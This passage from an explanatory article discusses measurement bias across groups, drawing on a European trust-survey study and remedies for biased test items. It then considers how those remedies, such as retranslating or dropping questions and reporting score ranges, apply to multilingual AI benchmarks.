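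Bratt tested how much the choice of scoring method matters, using answers about trust collected from 546,954 people in 39 European countries between 2002 and 2024. Three questions measured trust in other people, and three measured trust in parliament, politicians and the legal system. Bratt compared each country's simple average with a score from the alignment method, which adjusts for items that work differently between countries. In each of the 11 survey rounds, the two sets of country scores correlated at 0.98 or higher.

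Agreement was sometimes much worse when Bratt followed one country over time. For political trust, the correlation was 0.90 in the United Kingdom and 0.79 in Belgium. This is probably because trust differs widely between countries, so small shifts in how the questions work hardly affect the countries' ranking. Changes within one country are smaller, so the same shifts can distort them. Simple averages also made the estimates look too certain. In the latest round, the margins of error for political trust overlapped in 5.5 percent of comparisons between countries with simple averages and 10.1 percent with the adjusted scores.

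Two methods can agree closely and still share a bias, and Bratt found what looks like one. During the pandemic, nine of 31 countries replaced interviewers with questionnaires that people filled in themselves. Reported trust fell sharply in those countries and recovered when the interviewers returned, probably because people give more flattering answers to an interviewer. The pandemic may have lowered trust too, but there was no such drop in countries that kept their interviewers.

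The invariance test did not detect the problem. In the 23 countries that took part in all three rounds, it flagged 18 percent of the parameters for political trust in the affected round, compared with 27 percent in the round before and 23 percent in the round after. This counts against the claim by Leitgöb and colleagues that invariance "simply guarantees that the measures at hand can be compared." Simple averages did no better, since they fell along with the adjusted scores. The problem was visible only because the same countries had answered the same questions before and after, and because Bratt knew which countries had changed their method.

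### What the remedies cost

Suppose Italian speakers do 7 percentage points worse than English speakers on 16 items of a 20-item test and 22 points worse on the other four. The gap averages 10 points across all 20 items, but the gap an analyst reports depends on how they handle those four items.

| Remedy | Reported gap | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the test alone | 10 points | The gap includes any bias in the four items |
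| Drop the four items | 7 points | The test is shorter and covers less |
| Keep them, but let their difficulties differ between groups | About 7 points | The comparison rests on the other 16 items |
| Use separate norms for each group | None | Any real difference disappears too |
| Report a range over choices of items | 7 to 10 points | There is no single answer |

Dropping items is simple, but it makes scores less reliable. If the 20 items have a reliability of 0.80, 16 similar items will have about 0.76. Dropping items can also create bias. If two items favor Italian speakers and two favor the other group, removing only the two that hurt Italian speakers leaves a test that favors Italian speakers by 0.3 of an item. FLUX's developers kept their flagged items because they could find no fault in the content.

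Letting the four difficulties differ keeps the items useful for comparing people within each group. But with many groups, the analyst may end up comparing Spanish with English on one set of items and Swahili with English on another. Leitgöb and colleagues report that some studies found this kind of partial invariance insufficient, while later simulations found that it worked well under various conditions.

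Two newer methods require no decision about particular items. Alignment assumes that most items work alike and a few differ a lot, while Bayesian approximate invariance assumes that many items differ slightly and that the differences average to zero. In the earlier five-item example, where most items were fair, the second assumption would overestimate the focal group's ability by 0.28 logits. With only five items, it is hard to tell from the data which assumption is correct.

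Separate norms, like the new ones for Indian government schools, cannot be used to compare the groups, and they can overcorrect. If 7 points of the gap reflect a real difference in schooling, an employer who treats the two group averages as equal will overestimate the Italian speakers.

Reporting a range is the most candid of these remedies, and the range can come with a margin of error. If we treat the 20 items as a random sample of all the items the test could have contained, the variation between them gives the ten-point gap a standard error of about 1.4 points. Adding items would reduce this error, but testing more people would not. Like the other calculations in the table, however, the range leaves out any disadvantage that affects all the items equally.

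The two remaining remedies require new data. To repair a translation, survey researchers often have two translators work independently and then reconcile their versions with a reviewer. An adjudicator settles the remaining questions, and the researchers try out the result. This is slow, and it helps only if the wording caused the shift. In the translated science exams, measurable differences in wording explained little of the DIF. Checking scores against later performance may take years, and the measure of that performance may be as biased as the test.

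### Which remedies suit AI benchmarks?

Benchmark makers can replace a question in an afternoon and retest a model as often as they can afford to, so some of the remedies are much easier to apply to benchmarks than to tests of people.

| Remedy | What is easier with AI models | What is still difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Drop items | Makers can write replacements and rerun the models | Removing questions that some models fail may favor those models |
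| Let difficulties differ | Each model can answer both versions | Reliable estimates need many independent models |
| Repair translations | The same models can answer the old and new wording | Nobody can retest a model that its developer has withdrawn |
| Use separate norms | A ranking within Swahili helps a user choose a model for Swahili | It hides how much worse the models do in Swahili than in English |
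| Report a range | Rescoring saved answers costs almost nothing | It requires the answers to individual questions |
| Check outside outcomes | Models can attempt real tasks repeatedly | An AI judge may share the benchmark's bias |

Finding questions that work differently is most useful for repairing a test. Dhar and colleagues recommend retranslating or removing unstable questions, and an experiment could show whether retranslation works. Suppose an analysis flags 60 of 250 Swahili questions as too hard. The test's makers could retranslate 30 of them, chosen at random, leave the other 30 alone, and run the same models on all 60 again. Some flagged questions looked hard only by chance and will seem easier the second time, even with the old wording. The 30 unchanged questions would measure that effect, and any further improvement in the other 30 would come from the new translation. The translators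 should not see the models' answers, because they might then rewrite questions until the models happen to solve them.

When a test's makers reissue questions, scores on the old and new versions are not directly comparable, so the makers have to rerun every model they want to keep in the ranking. If they publish the new questions, later models may also train on them. Keeping the questions private avoids this, but then outsiders cannot inspect the translations.

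The problem that Sočan describes for individuals is usually small for AI models. A model can answer thousands of questions several times each, so luck has little effect on its total. If the reliability is 0.99 instead of 0.8, the two-point correction in the earlier example shrinks to 0.1. Running the same questions again does not reduce the remaining uncertainty, which is about which questions the benchmark should contain. Zheng and Yang's rescoring of MMLU showed that the choice of questions can determine the order of nearly tied models. When one model leads another by less than a point, the range of scores across different choices of questions is therefore more informative than a single score.
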